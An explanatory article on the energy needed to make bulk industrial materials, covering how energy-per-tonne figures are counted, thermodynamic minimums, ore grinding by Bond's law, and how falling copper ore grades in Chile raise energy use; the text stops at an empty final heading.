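# The energy needed to make steel, aluminum, copper, cement and silicon, and the limit it sets on industrial growth

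## What an energy-per-tonne figure includes

An industrial base is the stock of mines, power plants, factories and machines with which a society makes its goods, new mines and machines among them. It consists mostly of a few bulk materials, and each of these takes a measurable amount of energy per tonne to make. Anyone who wants to know how much energy a second base would take, and how soon the first one could supply it, can start from a short sum. Multiply the mass m of each material in the new plants and machines by its energy intensity e, the energy that goes into one tonne of it, and add up:

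E = m₁e₁ + m₂e₂ + m₃e₃ + …

Shaping, hauling and assembling the parts take further energy on top of E. Dividing the total by the power that the existing plants can spare gives a time. (For a single power plant, dividing by the plant's own output gives its energy payback time.)

The masses come from engineering drawings and parts lists. The intensities, in gigajoules (GJ) or megawatt-hours (MWh) per tonne, come from trade associations, government agencies and academic studies. Two intensities for the same metal can differ by a factor of four and both be correct, because they include different things.

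Steel, cement, aluminum, copper and silicon account for most of such a sum. Steel goes into frames, machines, pipes and rails. According to *Energy use in the steel industry*, from the world steelmakers' association worldsteel, mills made 1,849 million tonnes of crude steel, meaning steel as first cast, in 2025. Cement accounts for most of the energy in concrete. Hatfield (2026), in *Cement*, a chapter of the U.S. Geological Survey's yearly commodity summaries, estimates world output at 3.8 billion tonnes. In other chapters of the summaries, Merrill (2026), in *Aluminum*, estimates 74 million tonnes of new metal from smelters, and Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, estimates 23 million tonnes of mined copper and 29 million tonnes of refined copper, some of it from scrap. Schnebele (2026), in *Silicon*, gives 4.6 million tonnes of silicon metal, excluding the United States, whose figures the Survey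 withholds to protect company data. Only part of that silicon is used in solar cells and chips.

Aluminum, copper and silicon together make up less than 2% of the combined tonnage, but they belong in the sum because power lines, motors, solar panels and computers require them. A tonne of aluminum or purified silicon also takes far more energy than a tonne of steel or cement.

### Fuel and electricity

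Final energy is the fuel and electricity delivered to the plant. Primary energy counts electricity as the fuel a power station would burn to generate it. One MWh of electricity is 3.6 GJ of final energy, but 9 to 10 GJ of primary energy if the power station turns 36 to 40% of its fuel's heat into electricity. RITE, a Japanese research institute, assumed 33.3% in a comparison of steelmaking energy, which gives 10.8 GJ per MWh.

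The choice can change which of two plants appears to use less energy. Suppose one plant burns 20 GJ of coal to make a tonne of metal, and another makes a tonne of the same metal using only 4 MWh of electricity. The electric plant uses less final energy, 14.4 GJ against 20 GJ. When its electricity is converted at the RITE rate, it uses more, 43 GJ against 20 GJ.

An energy-per-tonne figure also depends on smaller conventions. RITE counts fuels at their lower heating value, which excludes the heat that water vapor in the exhaust would release if it condensed. For natural gas, the higher heating value, which includes that heat, is about a tenth larger. RITE also raises the energy of coke (coal baked into nearly pure carbon) by 17% to cover losses in the coke ovens, and counts 6.48 megajoules for each cubic meter of oxygen, which is 0.6 kWh of electricity at RITE's own conversion rate.

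Primary energy is the right measure for working out how much coal and gas power stations burn to supply a plant. It is misleading for estimating how fast a solar-powered industrial base could grow, because solar electricity uses no fuel, and multiplying it by three overstates the energy needed. For that estimate, fuel and electricity should be listed separately, both as delivered. Tables of embodied energy (all the energy used to make an object, from ore to finished product) usually give primary energy, so their entries need converting first. That is hard when the conversion factor is missing. worldsteel's *Sustainability Indicators Report 2025* (2025) gives an industry average of 20.95 GJ per tonne of crude steel for 2024, with no conversion factor for electricity beside it.

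### Where the counting starts and stops

The boundary of a figure is the list of process steps whose energy it covers. For a metal, the full list is mining, concentrating or refining the ore, separating the metal from oxygen or sulfur, casting it, and rolling or drawing it into a usable shape. Few published figures cover all of these steps.

The International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity* gives two values for electrolysis, the step in which smelters make aluminum by passing a strong direct current through aluminum oxide dissolved in molten salt. The DC value counts only the direct current through the cells. The AC value also includes the losses in converting alternating to direct current and the power used by auxiliaries such as pollution control. Both values stop at the point when workers tap the liquid metal, so they exclude casting. They also exclude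 mining, refining the oxide and making the carbon electrodes. The institute warns that the data do not suit life-cycle assessment, but people tend to quote them as the energy needed to make aluminum.

For steel, the upstream part (mining, preparing and transporting raw materials) is modest. worldsteel puts it at about 10% of the total energy for steel from a blast furnace, the tall shaft in which coke turns iron ore into liquid iron, and about 5% for steel from an electric arc furnace, which melts scrap or solid iron. The downstream part can be larger. Fruehan, Fortini and colleagues (2000), in *Theoretical Minimum Energies To Produce Steel for Selected Conditions*, a study for the U.S. Department of Energy, found that mills in the United States, Japan and Europe used 2.0 to 2.4 GJ per tonne for hot rolling flat products and another 1.0 to 1.4 GJ for cold rolling. Mills also trim metal off,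 so a tonne of sheet takes more than a tonne of crude steel, and the energy per tonne depends on which product is counted.

A blast furnace also gives off gas that can be burned as fuel. Fruehan and colleagues subtract the energy in this gas, 5.4 to 5.6 GJ per tonne of iron, from the energy the furnace takes in. Their theoretical minimum for the furnace is 9.8 GJ per tonne with the deduction and would be about 15 GJ without it. The deduction is fair if the gas is used, and steelworks do use it. According to worldsteel, gases from coke ovens, blast furnaces and steel converters typically cover more than 60% of a plant's energy needs. Adding the coal a plant buys to the gas it burns counts the same energy twice.

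An energy-per-tonne figure can leave out the energy used to make scrap. The same study gives a minimum of 7.9 GJ per tonne for liquid steel from the blast furnace route, less than the 9.8 GJ per tonne for the iron from which the steel is made. The converter that turns iron into steel produces enough surplus heat to melt 290 kg of scrap for each tonne of iron, and 1,240 kg of steel comes out. Dividing 9.8 by 1.24 gives 7.9. This calculation counts the scrap's energy as zero, although Fruehan and colleagues point out that scrap carries the "invested" energy once used to make it from ore.

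Some large disagreements between published figures come from what each figure covers and how it counts electricity. For steel made from scrap in an electric arc furnace, Fruehan and colleagues report an actual use of 2.1 to 2.4 GJ per tonne, while worldsteel's *Sustainability Indicators 2023 report* (2023) lists 10.2 GJ. The lower figure covers only the furnace and counts electricity at 3.6 GJ per MWh. If all of that energy were electricity, counting the fuel burned to generate it would raise the figure to 6 or 7 GJ. worldsteel uses data for whole sites and includes some purchased inputs, so rolling and oxygen plausibly account for much of the remaining difference. The two figures are also more than twenty years apart.

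### Surveys, databases and averages

Industry surveys collect what plants consumed in a given year. They are the best evidence on real operation, but companies choose whether to answer. For its 2025 report, worldsteel had data from 93 companies and associations that account for 51% of world steel output; 75 volunteered their data, and the rest came from public documents. According to worldsteel's *Climate action data collection*, the energy average comes from about 200 sites a year, all of them members' sites, and participation is uneven across regions. The aluminum institute also relies on voluntary reports, but it uses outside sources or estimates for China and for the world total. By Merrill's estimate, China smelted 45 million of the world's 74 million tonnes of aluminum in 2025.

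A life-cycle database covers everything that went into a product. worldsteel also has one, which covers 17 steel products from the mine to the factory gate. Maciel, in slides on worldsteel's data systems, describes the database as focused on the product and the survey method as focused on the site, with a separate international standard for each. A survey figure is suited to estimating how much energy a steelworks will draw. The life-cycle figure is better for estimating the energy needed to make a beam or a sheet, including mining and rolling. Because it already includes mining, adding a separate estimate for mining would count that energy twice.

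An average also depends on the mix of processes. The worldsteel average weights three steelmaking routes by their share of output, and the scrap route uses less than half the energy of the others. If the world melts more scrap, the average falls even if no plant becomes more efficient. *Iron and Steel* (Tuck, 2026) reports that the world made 1.88 billion tonnes of raw steel in 2024 but only 1.28 billion tonnes of pig iron, the blast furnace's product. Scrap supplied most of the difference.

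Old and new plants using the same route also differ in energy use. The U.S. Department of Energy (2017) separates four levels for American industry. "Current typical" is the energy plants used in 2010. "State of the art" is what they would use with the best technology already running anywhere, and "practical minimum" is what they would use if techniques now under development worked out. The thermodynamic minimum is lower still, and no plant reaches it. For an industrial base built from scratch, the state-of-the-art figure is usually the fairer assumption, and the current typical figure is a cautious upper one.

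### The least energy physics allows

The thermodynamic minimum is the least energy that can turn the raw material into the product, whatever the machine. For iron the main ore mineral is hematite, Fe₂O₃, and the task is to pull the oxygen off:

Fe₂O₃ → 2 Fe + 1½ O₂

The Gibbs free energy of this reaction is the part of the energy that must be supplied as work, such as electricity, and cannot come as heat from the surroundings. It is 742 kilojoules per mole of hematite at 25 °C. A mole of hematite contains two moles of iron, which weigh 2 × 55.85 = 111.7 grams, so the energy needed is 742 / 0.1117, or about 6,640 kilojoules per kilogram of iron (6.6 GJ per tonne).

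Other published minimums for iron differ because they count different things. The total energy of the reaction is 824 kilojoules per mole, or 7.4 GJ per tonne; the extra 0.7 GJ is heat that an ideal process could absorb from its surroundings. Fruehan and colleagues use total energy and also require the iron to come out liquid. Their minimum is 8.62 GJ per tonne, including 1.27 GJ for heating and melting. The remaining 7.35 GJ agrees with 7.4 within their stated uncertainty of 1 to 3%.

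Real plants use more, partly because of impurities. Fruehan and colleagues calculate 9.8 GJ for a blast furnace with pure ore, which is higher than 8.62 GJ because the iron leaves with 5% carbon dissolved in it. The figure rises to 10.2 GJ when the ore contains 6% other minerals, which the furnace has to heat and melt along with the lime that carries them off. Ash in the coke and small amounts of silicon and manganese in the iron bring it to 10.4 GJ. Actual furnaces used 13 to 14 GJ. Most of the remaining gap comes from things the calculation leaves out, such as heat escaping through furnace walls, losses in motors and blowers, and metal that never reaches the product.

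Heat losses matter most where the ideal process would need almost no energy. Rolling a hot slab into sheet takes 0.03 GJ per tonne in theory, but mills used 2.0 to 2.4 GJ because they let slabs cool and then reheated them. Sending slabs hot from the caster to the rolling mill cuts rolling energy by about 80%.

Running a reaction faster also takes more energy. At its minimum energy, a reaction is in balance and makes no net product, so operators drive it with extra voltage, extra heat or more gas than the chemistry consumes. Driving it harder raises both the plant's output and the energy used per tonne. Operators could drive it more gently and build a larger plant, but building that plant would take energy from the same supply.

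The theoretical minimum energy is a useful benchmark for iron and aluminum, where most of the energy goes into breaking chemical bonds. For copper from sulfide ore, the minimum is negative because burning off the sulfur releases more energy than freeing the metal consumes. Producing this copper still takes energy, mainly to dig and crush the rock.

### Checking a published figure

- Route: does the figure describe metal from ore, metal from scrap, or a blend? A base that doubles in size gets most of its metal from ore, because the scrap on hand is only what earlier years discarded, and a blended average will come out too low.
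- Boundary: which step does the count begin with, where does it end, and is the tonne in the denominator crude metal or a finished product? Look for credits for exported gas or power.
- Convention: how many GJ stand for one MWh? Where the source gives no factor, compare it with a delivered-energy figure for the same steps. For an all-electric process, a ratio near three points to primary energy.
- Year: when did the plants run, and did the method change in between? worldsteel added steel from direct reduced iron (solid iron made from ore with gas) to its average in 2022 and did not recalculate earlier years.
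- Sample: what share of world output does the figure cover, and who chose to report? Companies that measure their energy closely enough to publish it are probably not the worst performers.

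## Mining, crushing and grinding ore

Most of what a metal mine digs up is waste. The U.S. Department of Energy (2013) counted about 5 tons of material for each ton of iron ore product at American mines in 2000, and 625 tons for each ton of copper. Moving and breaking a tonne of rock takes only tens of kilowatt-hours (kWh), so mining accounts for little of the energy needed to make a tonne of iron. For copper, the mine can use more energy than the smelter and refinery do. Crushing and grinding (comminution) usually take the largest share of a mine's electricity.

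### Energy at each step

Miners drill holes in the rock, fill them with explosive and blast the rock into lumps up to about a meter across. Shovels load the lumps onto trucks, which take ore to the crusher and waste rock to a dump. Crushers squeeze the ore until it breaks into pieces centimeters across. The ore then goes with water into mills, rotating steel drums in which tumbling steel balls grind it to about 0.1 mm. In flotation, the last step, chemicals make the copper minerals repel water, and air bubbles lift them out of the slurry.

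*Energy Use in the Copper Industry* breaks down the energy used by a model open pit that Charles Pitt and Milton Wadsworth worked out in 1980. The ore holds 0.55% copper, so each tonne of metal takes 211 tonnes of ore, and mining each tonne of ore means removing 1.25 tonnes of waste rock. The original figures are in Btu per ton of copper and appear to count electricity as primary energy, as the Department of Energy's mining study does. The table converts them to kWh per tonne and divides electricity by three to give the amount delivered.

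| Step | Energy source | kWh per tonne of rock handled | kWh per tonne of ore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling | electricity | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Blasting | explosives | 2.7 | 6 |
| Loading | electricity | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Hauling | diesel | 9 | 20 |
| Crushing | electricity | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Grinding | electricity | 10 | 10 |
| Flotation, pumping, filtering | electricity | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The last two columns differ for the first four steps because the mine must also blast and haul the waste rock. Making the steel that wears off the balls and mill linings takes roughly another 10 kWh per tonne of ore, and making the flotation chemicals takes 5. The blasting figure probably includes the manufacture of the explosive, because common mining explosive releases about 1 kWh per kilogram and mines use well under a kilogram per tonne of rock.

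Mining trucks use far more energy than is needed to lift the rock. In one pit 229 meters deep, raising a tonne of rock to the surface takes 0.6 kWh, but the trucks burn 9 kWh of diesel per tonne. Diesel engines lose more than half of the fuel's energy as heat, and the trucks are heavy and run empty half the time. A conveyor belt needs about 0.4 kWh of electricity per tonne for each kilometer.

The model is old, and newer mines appear to use more electricity for grinding. Cambero and Madry, in *Chile copper mining costs highest in Americas, threatening new investment, report says*, cite a Chilean Copper Commission estimate that grinding energy costs $2.40 to $3 per tonne of ore processed in Chile. At a tariff of 11.1 cents per kWh (the article says dollars, evidently by mistake), that is 22 to 27 kWh per tonne.

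Iron ore needs much less processing. Some of it only needs crushing, but magnetite, a magnetic iron mineral that often comes in low-grade rock, also needs grinding. The Northern Miner's *Mining legacy processes setting the industry behind in sustainability targets* gives 0.23 GJ (64 kWh) per tonne of shipped ore for processing magnetite and up to 0.16 GJ for mining it. A tonne of iron takes a little over 1.5 tonnes of this ore, so mining and processing use about 0.6 GJ per tonne of iron, compared with the 13 to 14 GJ that blast furnaces used.

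### Bond's law

Engineers estimate grinding energy with a formula that Fred Bond, of the equipment maker Allis-Chalmers, published in 1952:

W = WI × (10/√P − 10/√F)

W is the energy in kWh per tonne. By weight, 80% of the feed is smaller than F microns (thousandths of a millimeter), and 80% of the product is smaller than P microns. WI is the work index, which measures how hard the ore is to grind. If the feed is very coarse, 10/√F is close to zero, and if the product is 100 microns, 10/√P is 1. The work index is therefore the energy needed to grind a tonne of very large lumps to 100 microns. Laboratories measure it in a small standard ball mill by weighing how much fine material each turn produces.

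The formula can also be used in reverse to test a running plant. Metcom's *What exactly is ‘Work Index’* gives the example of a mill that draws 3,150 kW and grinds 450 tonnes an hour from 2,500 to 212 microns. The mill uses 3,150 / 450 = 7.0 kWh per tonne. The formula's bracket is 0.687 − 0.200 = 0.487, so the plant's work index is 7.0 / 0.487 = 14.4 kWh per tonne.

Now take a copper ore with a work index of 14, a typical value, and grind it from 1 cm (10,000 microns) to 0.1 mm (100 microns):

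W = 14 × (10/√100 − 10/√10,000) = 14 × (1 − 0.1) = 12.6 kWh per tonne

Grinding ore that contains 0.55% copper from 10 mm to 0.1 mm takes 2.7 MWh per tonne of metal, and twice that if the grade halves. Starting from 5 cm lumps would add only 0.8 kWh per tonne of ore, because almost all the energy goes into fine grinding. Going from 10 mm to 1 mm takes 3.0 kWh per tonne of ore, and going from 1 mm to 0.1 mm takes 9.6 kWh. Grinding on to 0.01 mm would take another 30 kWh.

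Bond's law is an empirical fit and is less reliable for very coarse and very fine material. *HPGR Comminution Circuit Specific Energy* (2016) uses equations by the engineer Steve Morrell in which the exponent, fixed at one half in Bond's formula, changes with particle size. Morrell also gives each ore one hardness value for grinding down to 0.75 mm and another for finer grinding.

### Why fine particles take so much energy

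Breaking rock creates new surface. The surface area of a tonne of particles is inversely proportional to their size, so 0.1 mm particles have ten times the area of 1 mm particles. Peter von Rittinger, a nineteenth-century engineer, proposed that grinding energy is proportional to the new surface area. By his rule, a tenfold finer product would take about ten times the energy, while Bond's square-root rule gives about three times. Small particles are also stronger, because rock breaks at existing cracks and a small piece contains fewer of them.

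Only 1 to 2% of a mill's energy goes into creating new surface on the ore, according to *Energy Use in the Copper Industry*. Most of the rest becomes heat in the slurry. Balls strike each other and the lining, and many of the blows that hit ore are too weak to break it.

Estimates of how much energy a better machine could save depend on what counts as useful work. Fuerstenau points out in *A new approach to assessing energy efficiency, grindability and HPGR technology* (2014) that a particle must be squeezed hard before it cracks, and that most of that strain energy cannot be recovered afterwards. Any machine will therefore look very inefficient if its energy use is compared with the energy of the new surfaces it creates. The mineral engineer Klaus Schönert proposed a more realistic baseline, the energy needed to break single particles by slow compression. Estimates of tumbling mills' efficiency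 still differ widely. *An attempt to a full energy balance* (2022) cites figures of about 1% and perhaps 10%, along with some much lower.

Plants can save energy by grinding no finer than necessary. According to the Sustainable Minerals Institute at the University of Queensland, waste can make up as much as 99% of the ore, so the first grind only has to free enough of it to throw away. A particle with as little as 10% copper mineral on its surface will still float, and the plant then regrinds the much smaller mass that floated. How fine the first grind must be depends on the ore. In the institute's comparison, a fine-grained ore ground to 70 microns took 70 kWh per tonne of freed waste, while another ore ground to 170 microns took 22 kWh.

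### Grinding's share of mine energy and world electricity

Published estimates of comminution's share of mine energy range from 21% to 53%, and much of the spread comes from how diesel is counted. *Proportion of Energy Attributable to Comminution* (Ballantyne, Powell and Tiang, 2012) collected data on the major gold and copper producers in Australia and estimated missing values from relationships among the rest. Comminution used 52% of the mines' electricity but only 21% of their total reported energy, which includes diesel at its full heat content. Counting only the diesel energy that engines turn into motion raises the share to 36%. In the model pit above, comminution similarly takes about 70% of the electricity but 28% of the delivered energy.

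Ballantyne and Powell (2014), in *Benchmarking comminution energy consumption for the processing of copper and gold ores*, widened the survey to mines that produced 15% of the world's gold and 24% of its copper. They ranked the mines by the energy used for crushing and grinding per unit of metal, so that operators could compare their sites with others. The survey leaves out iron ore and industrial minerals, so it does not establish the world total.

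Later estimates differ on how much of a mine's energy and of the world's electricity goes to crushing and grinding. *Reducing the Daily Grind* (2021), from the Sustainable Minerals Institute, gave about 40% of a mine's energy, and 0.4% of world electricity for base and precious metals alone. *Grinding down energy consumption in comminution* repeats larger figures from an industry body, the Coalition for Eco-Efficient Comminution: 53% of mine energy and 3% of world electricity. The same breakdown of mine energy gives digging and hauling only 10%, which would be far too low for an open pit if diesel were counted at its full heat content. *Mining legacy processes setting the industry behind in sustainability targets* cites a 2021 review by the consultancy Engeco for Weir, which makes mining equipment. The review attributes 46% of mining energy to diesel equipment, 15% to ventilation and 14%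 to other electricity, which leaves 25% for crushing and grinding.

The world figure can be checked against the total energy used in mining. *Global energy consumption of the mineral mining industry* (Aramendia, Brockway and colleagues, 2023) estimates that mining 59 minerals, excluding fossil fuels, takes about 1.7% of the world's final energy. It also cites the International Energy Agency's figure of just under 1%, which may miss informal mines, and an estimate of 3 to 4% by Holmberg and colleagues. If crushing and grinding take a quarter of mining energy, and electricity is about a fifth of all final energy, these totals imply that crushing and grinding use 1 to 5% of world electricity, with a middle estimate of about 2%. The Coalition's 3% is therefore possible for all minerals together, but it is probably high, because sand, stone and much iron ore need little or no grinding.

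### Ways to use less energy

The Department of Energy estimated that American mines, including coal mines, could save 667 trillion of the 1,246 trillion Btu they used each year, with 356 trillion of the saving coming from better grinding. These figures are primary energy, so the saving in delivered electricity would be about a third as large. Where the department found no published limit for a machine, it assumed that research could close two-thirds of the gap between the best current practice and the theoretical minimum.

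With finer blasting, the explosive does some of the breaking that the crusher would otherwise do. This saves little crushing energy, because by Bond's law, reducing half-meter lumps to 1 cm takes only 1.2 kWh per tonne at a work index of 14. The larger saving is in the mill, where smaller, already cracked feed goes through faster, so each tonne takes less energy to grind.

High-pressure grinding rolls squeeze a bed of rock between two counter-rotating cylinders, so that particles break against one another. This wastes less energy than grinding with tumbling balls. Rojas and Viljoen, analysts at the consultancy CRU, expect the rolls to lower energy consumption by 20 to 40% at planned Chilean projects. For the 12.6 kWh-per-tonne ore above, that would save 2.5 to 5 kWh per tonne.

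But the rolls work on dry rock and need long conveyors to carry it between the machines and the screens. At Cerro Verde, a copper mine in Peru, the Sustainable Minerals Institute's *Energy Curve Enhancement Blog 8* counted 16 major conveyors, 7.4 km long in total, with 31 MW of motors. At 10,000 tonnes an hour that is 3.1 kWh per tonne, against about 0.4 kWh in a conventional plant. The 3.1 kWh is an upper estimate, because motors seldom run at their full rating. If the forecast saving covers only the machines that break the rock, the extra 2.7 kWh would cancel the saving at the low end of the forecast and halve it at the high end. For Chilean ore that takes 25 kWh per tonne, the conveyors would use up between a quarter and a half of the saving. Ballantyne, in *Optimising energy efficiency by including embodied energy in comminution circuits*, made the same correction for the Tropicana gold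 mine in Australia, and the rolls' advantage shrank there too.

Grinding rolls can replace the semi-autogenous mill, a large drum in which lumps of ore and some steel balls grind the ore, and they compare better with it when the energy used to make the steel is counted. The Sustainable Minerals Institute's *Energy Curve Enhancement Blog 7* puts this embodied energy at 4.8 to 6.6 kWh per kilogram of grinding balls and finds that semi-autogenous mills have the highest embodied energy relative to their electricity use. According to Ballantyne, the energy used to make balls and rods is equal to 15 to 40% of a mill's electricity use, and steel, conveyors and pumps together add 45% on average to the power of the mills and crushers. These percentages add the fuel used in steelmaking to electricity one for one, so they are better for comparing plants than for estimating electricity demand.

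Stirred mills suit fine grinding. A screw or a set of discs turns small beads in a stationary tank, and vertical models use about 20 to 25% less electricity than a ball mill doing the same work. On the step from 1 mm to 0.1 mm in the example, that would save about 2 kWh per tonne. Ballantyne and Powell (2014) found in *Benchmarking comminution energy consumption for improved efficiency* that a plant with both grinding rolls and stirred mills could make material finer than 75 microns with much less energy than a conventional one. Barrick Gold also improved its results on the same benchmark by making smaller, step-by-step efficiency upgrades to existing plants at its Cortez, Cowal and Mara North mines.

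Ore sorting removes low-grade rock before milling. Ballantyne and Powell credit a screening plant that sorted ore by size at Bougainville, a copper mine in Papua New Guinea, with reducing the grinding energy per tonne of copper. But the rejected rock contains some copper, and the mine has already used energy to blast and haul it. If sorting rejects a fifth of the model pit's ore and loses 5% of the copper, milling energy per tonne of copper falls by 16%, but mining energy rises by 5%. Hauling accounts for most of the total, so the whole site saves less than 3%.

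Coarse-particle flotation cells can lift larger grains, so the first grind can stop earlier. Stopping at 0.3 mm instead of 0.1 mm cuts the energy in the Bond example by 47%, from 12.6 to 6.7 kWh per tonne. This assumes that the plant can discard everything that does not float and does not have to regrind what does. If half of the ore still had to be ground to 0.1 mm, the second grind would use 3 kWh per tonne of original ore, and the saving would be 23%.

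## Copper and the falling grade of its ore

Copper conducts electricity better than any other cheap metal, but its ore contains only 0.58% copper on average, according to *Re-evaluating Copper Supply* (Philibert and Arndt, 2025), a study for the French research institute Ifri. The best long-term record of the energy used to produce copper comes from Chile, which mines about a quarter of the world's copper. Cochilco, the Chilean Copper Commission, surveys the country's mines, smelters and refineries every year.

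### Two routes from ore to metal

The method used to extract copper depends on the minerals in the ore. Near the surface, air and rainwater have turned many deposits into oxide minerals, which dissolve easily in acid. Deeper ore contains sulfides, which dissolve slowly but separate well by flotation.

Plants grind sulfide ore and float off a concentrate that is 20 to 30% copper and otherwise mostly iron and sulfur. Smelters dry the concentrate and blow it into a furnace with oxygen-rich air, where burning sulfur and iron supply much of the heat. The charge melts into two layers: a slag that carries off iron, and a heavier copper-iron sulfide called matte. In a second vessel, the converter, a blast of air burns off the remaining sulfur and iron. The smelter casts the copper, now about 99% pure, into slabs. At the refinery, an electric current dissolves these slabs in an acid bath and deposits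 99.99% pure copper on thin sheets.

The other route, for oxide ore and some low-grade sulfides, needs no fine grinding and no furnace. Workers heap up the ore and sprinkle it with dilute sulfuric acid for weeks or months. An organic liquid extracts the copper from the solution that drains from the heap, then releases it into a stronger acid (solvent extraction). An electric current then deposits the copper as pure metal (electrowinning).

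Both routes end in an electric cell, but an electrowinning cell uses about seven times as much energy as a refinery cell. Depositing a tonne of copper takes 843,000 ampere-hours, because each atom takes up two electrons, and the energy is this charge times the cell voltage. In a refinery cell, copper dissolves on one side and settles on the other, so about 0.3 volts is enough, and a tonne takes about 250 kWh. An electrowinning cell must also split water, so it needs at least 0.89 volts and in practice about 2, which comes to 1,700 kWh per tonne.

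The table gives the energy used in each step in Chile. The figures for mining, concentrating and leaching come from the 2024 survey in Cochilco's *Consumo energético de la minería del cobre al año 2024* (2025). Smelter fuel is the 2019 value in Cochilco's *Informe de actualización del consumo energético de la minería del cobre* (2020). Smelter and refinery electricity are the 2025 values for large operations in Cochilco's *Proyección de consumo de la energía eléctrica de la minería del cobre* (2026).

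| Step | Fuel, GJ per tonne of copper | Electricity, MWh per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Open-pit mining (both routes) | 12.3 | 0.2 |
| Crushing, grinding, flotation | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Smelting | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| Electrorefining | a little, to warm the bath | 0.4 |
| Leaching, solvent extraction, electrowinning | 3.2 | 3.8 |

The sulfide route adds up to 38 GJ per tonne of copper and the leaching route to 30. The leaching total is probably too low, because the mining row is an average over both kinds of ore and leach ore is poorer. Cochilco's totals imply that leaching plants treated about 330 tonnes of ore per tonne of copper, and concentrators about 165. If a tonne of leach ore takes as much diesel to mine as a tonne of other ore, the leaching route uses about 42 GJ. The true figure is probably below 42, since some of the leach ore had to be moved anyway to reach richer ore.

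### The 2024 survey

The survey covers 49 operations that produce 98% of Chile's copper. They used 199.452 million GJ of energy in 2024, 51% of it as electricity. Open pits took 42% of the energy, nearly all as diesel, and concentrators took 29%, nearly all as electricity. Leaching and electrowinning took 10%, seawater supply 6% and smelting 5%. Dividing the total by an output of about 5.5 million tonnes gives 36.2 GJ per tonne of copper.

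| Year | Fuel, GJ per tonne | Electricity, GJ per tonne | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 8.2 | 10.0 | 18.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 12.7 | 23.9 |
| 2019 | 14.8 | 15.5 | 30.3 |
| 2024 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 36.2 |

The 36.2 GJ per tonne leaves out the energy used to smelt and refine Chilean copper abroad. About 78% of Chile's copper leaves the mines as concentrate, and much of that is exported for smelting. China takes about half of the world's concentrate shipments. Cochilco's electricity figures imply that Chilean smelters handled about 1.0 million of the 4.3 million tonnes of copper in concentrate in 2025. Smelting and refining the rest at Chilean rates of energy use would add about 7 GJ per tonne to the national average, bringing it to 43 GJ. Foreign smelters may use less energy. Two Chilean smelters closed in recent years, and others had long stoppages, which raise the energy used per tonne.

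The survey also leaves out the fuel for shipping concentrate and the energy used to make explosives, steel grinding balls and flotation chemicals. At the rates in the 1980 model pit described earlier, these supplies would add about 12 GJ per tonne. An energy total for a new industrial base would count the grinding balls twice if it included them both here and under steel.

### Why energy rises as grade falls

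Let g be the ore grade, R the share of the copper that the concentrator recovers, e the energy to mine and concentrate a tonne of ore, and s the energy to smelt and refine a tonne of copper. One tonne of ore yields g × R tonnes of copper, so a tonne of copper takes 1/(g × R) tonnes of ore, and the total energy is

E = e / (g × R) + s

The first term is inversely proportional to the ore grade. The second hardly changes, because concentrators produce concentrate that is roughly 20 to 30% copper whatever the grade of the ore.

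Chilean data supply the values. Pits use 71.0 MJ of fuel and about 4.5 MJ of electricity per tonne of ore, including the energy for moving waste rock. Concentrators have averaged 78.3 MJ of electricity since 2010 and use about 2 MJ of fuel. That makes e about 156 MJ, or 43 kWh. (The concentrators' 78.3 MJ is 22 kWh and includes flotation, which suggests that the 22 to 27 kWh inferred earlier for grinding alone in Chile was too high.) The 1980 model pit recovered 86% of its copper, and s is 11.6 GJ from the table of steps. For ore with 0.6% copper:

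1 / (0.006 × 0.86) = 194 tonnes of ore

194 × 0.156 + 11.6 = 42 GJ per tonne of copper

| Grade | Ore per tonne of copper | Mining and concentrating, GJ | Smelting and refining, GJ | Total, GJ | Electricity within the total, MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 116 t | 18 | 12 | 30 | 4.5 |
| 0.6% | 194 t | 30 | 12 | 42 | 6.3 |
| 0.3% | 388 t | 60 | 12 | 72 | 10.8 |

Halving the ore grade from 0.6% to 0.3% doubles the energy used at the mine but raises the total by only 72%. The 42 GJ is close to the 43 GJ estimated from the survey.

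### What the simple rule leaves out

The rule treats e and R as constants. Chile's average grade fell from 0.75% in 2010 to 0.62% in 2024, which by itself would raise mining and concentrating energy by 21%, but total energy per tonne of copper rose 51.5%. Energy use rose by about 6.6 GJ per tonne in open pits, 4.9 in concentrators and 2 for seawater, and fell by 1.8 in leaching as oxide ore ran out.

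Part of the difference arises because the average combines concentrator ore with poorer leach ore. As leaching shrank, so did the share of leach ore in the average, which hid some of the decline in grade within each type. Concentrators needed about 40% more ore per tonne of copper in 2024 than in 2010.

The depth of a mine matters nearly as much as the grade of its ore. As a pit deepens, trucks climb farther, and miners must cut back the walls and haul away more waste rock. Fuel use per tonne of ore rose from 48.5 MJ in 2010 to 71.0 MJ in 2024. Underground mining avoids most of the waste rock but uses eight times as much electricity per tonne of ore as open-pit mining, mainly for ventilation, pumping and compressed air. Codelco, Chile's state mining company, is now moving from open-pit to underground mining at Chuquicamata, a century-old pit.

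Concentrators used only 4.8% more electricity per tonne of ore in 2024 than in 2010, although Cochilco reports that the rock became harder. Larger and better equipment probably offset most of the effect of the harder rock.

Northern Chile is a desert, and mines there increasingly pump water up from the coast. Cochilco estimates the electricity in kWh per cubic meter as 3.27 for desalination, plus 0.0047 for each meter of height and 0.0016 for each kilometer of pipe. Ramirez and Holden (2026), in *Water, energy pressures are driving up Chile's mining costs*, describe a 170 km pipeline to the Escondida mine, 3,200 meters above sea level. The formula gives

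3.27 + 0.0047 × 3,200 + 0.0016 × 170 = 18.6 kWh per cubic meter

Philibert and Arndt put the water needed at 50 to 100 cubic meters per tonne of copper. A mine like Escondida that used only desalinated water would use 0.9 to 1.9 MWh, or 3 to 7 GJ, per tonne of copper to supply its water. The Chilean average is lower, at 2 GJ, because many mines still draw on rivers and groundwater. Ore grade affects this energy use only because poorer ore needs more water per tonne of metal.

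Recovery also tends to fall with grade. A plant that recovers 86% of the copper from ore with 0.55% copper loses copper equal to 0.08% of the ore's mass. If it lost the same amount from each tonne of ore with 0.3% copper, recovery would drop to 74%, and mining and concentrating would take 70 GJ instead of the 60 GJ needed at 86% recovery. Low-grade ore also often has finer mineral grains, which need finer grinding.

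By-products, by contrast, lower the energy attributed to copper. Many copper mines also produce molybdenum, gold or silver, and analysts often divide a mine's energy among its products by revenue. If copper earns 80% of the revenue at a mine with 0.6% ore, its share of the 30 GJ is 24 GJ. The mine still uses 30 GJ, and a builder who needs only copper has to supply all of it.

### How steeply will energy rise?

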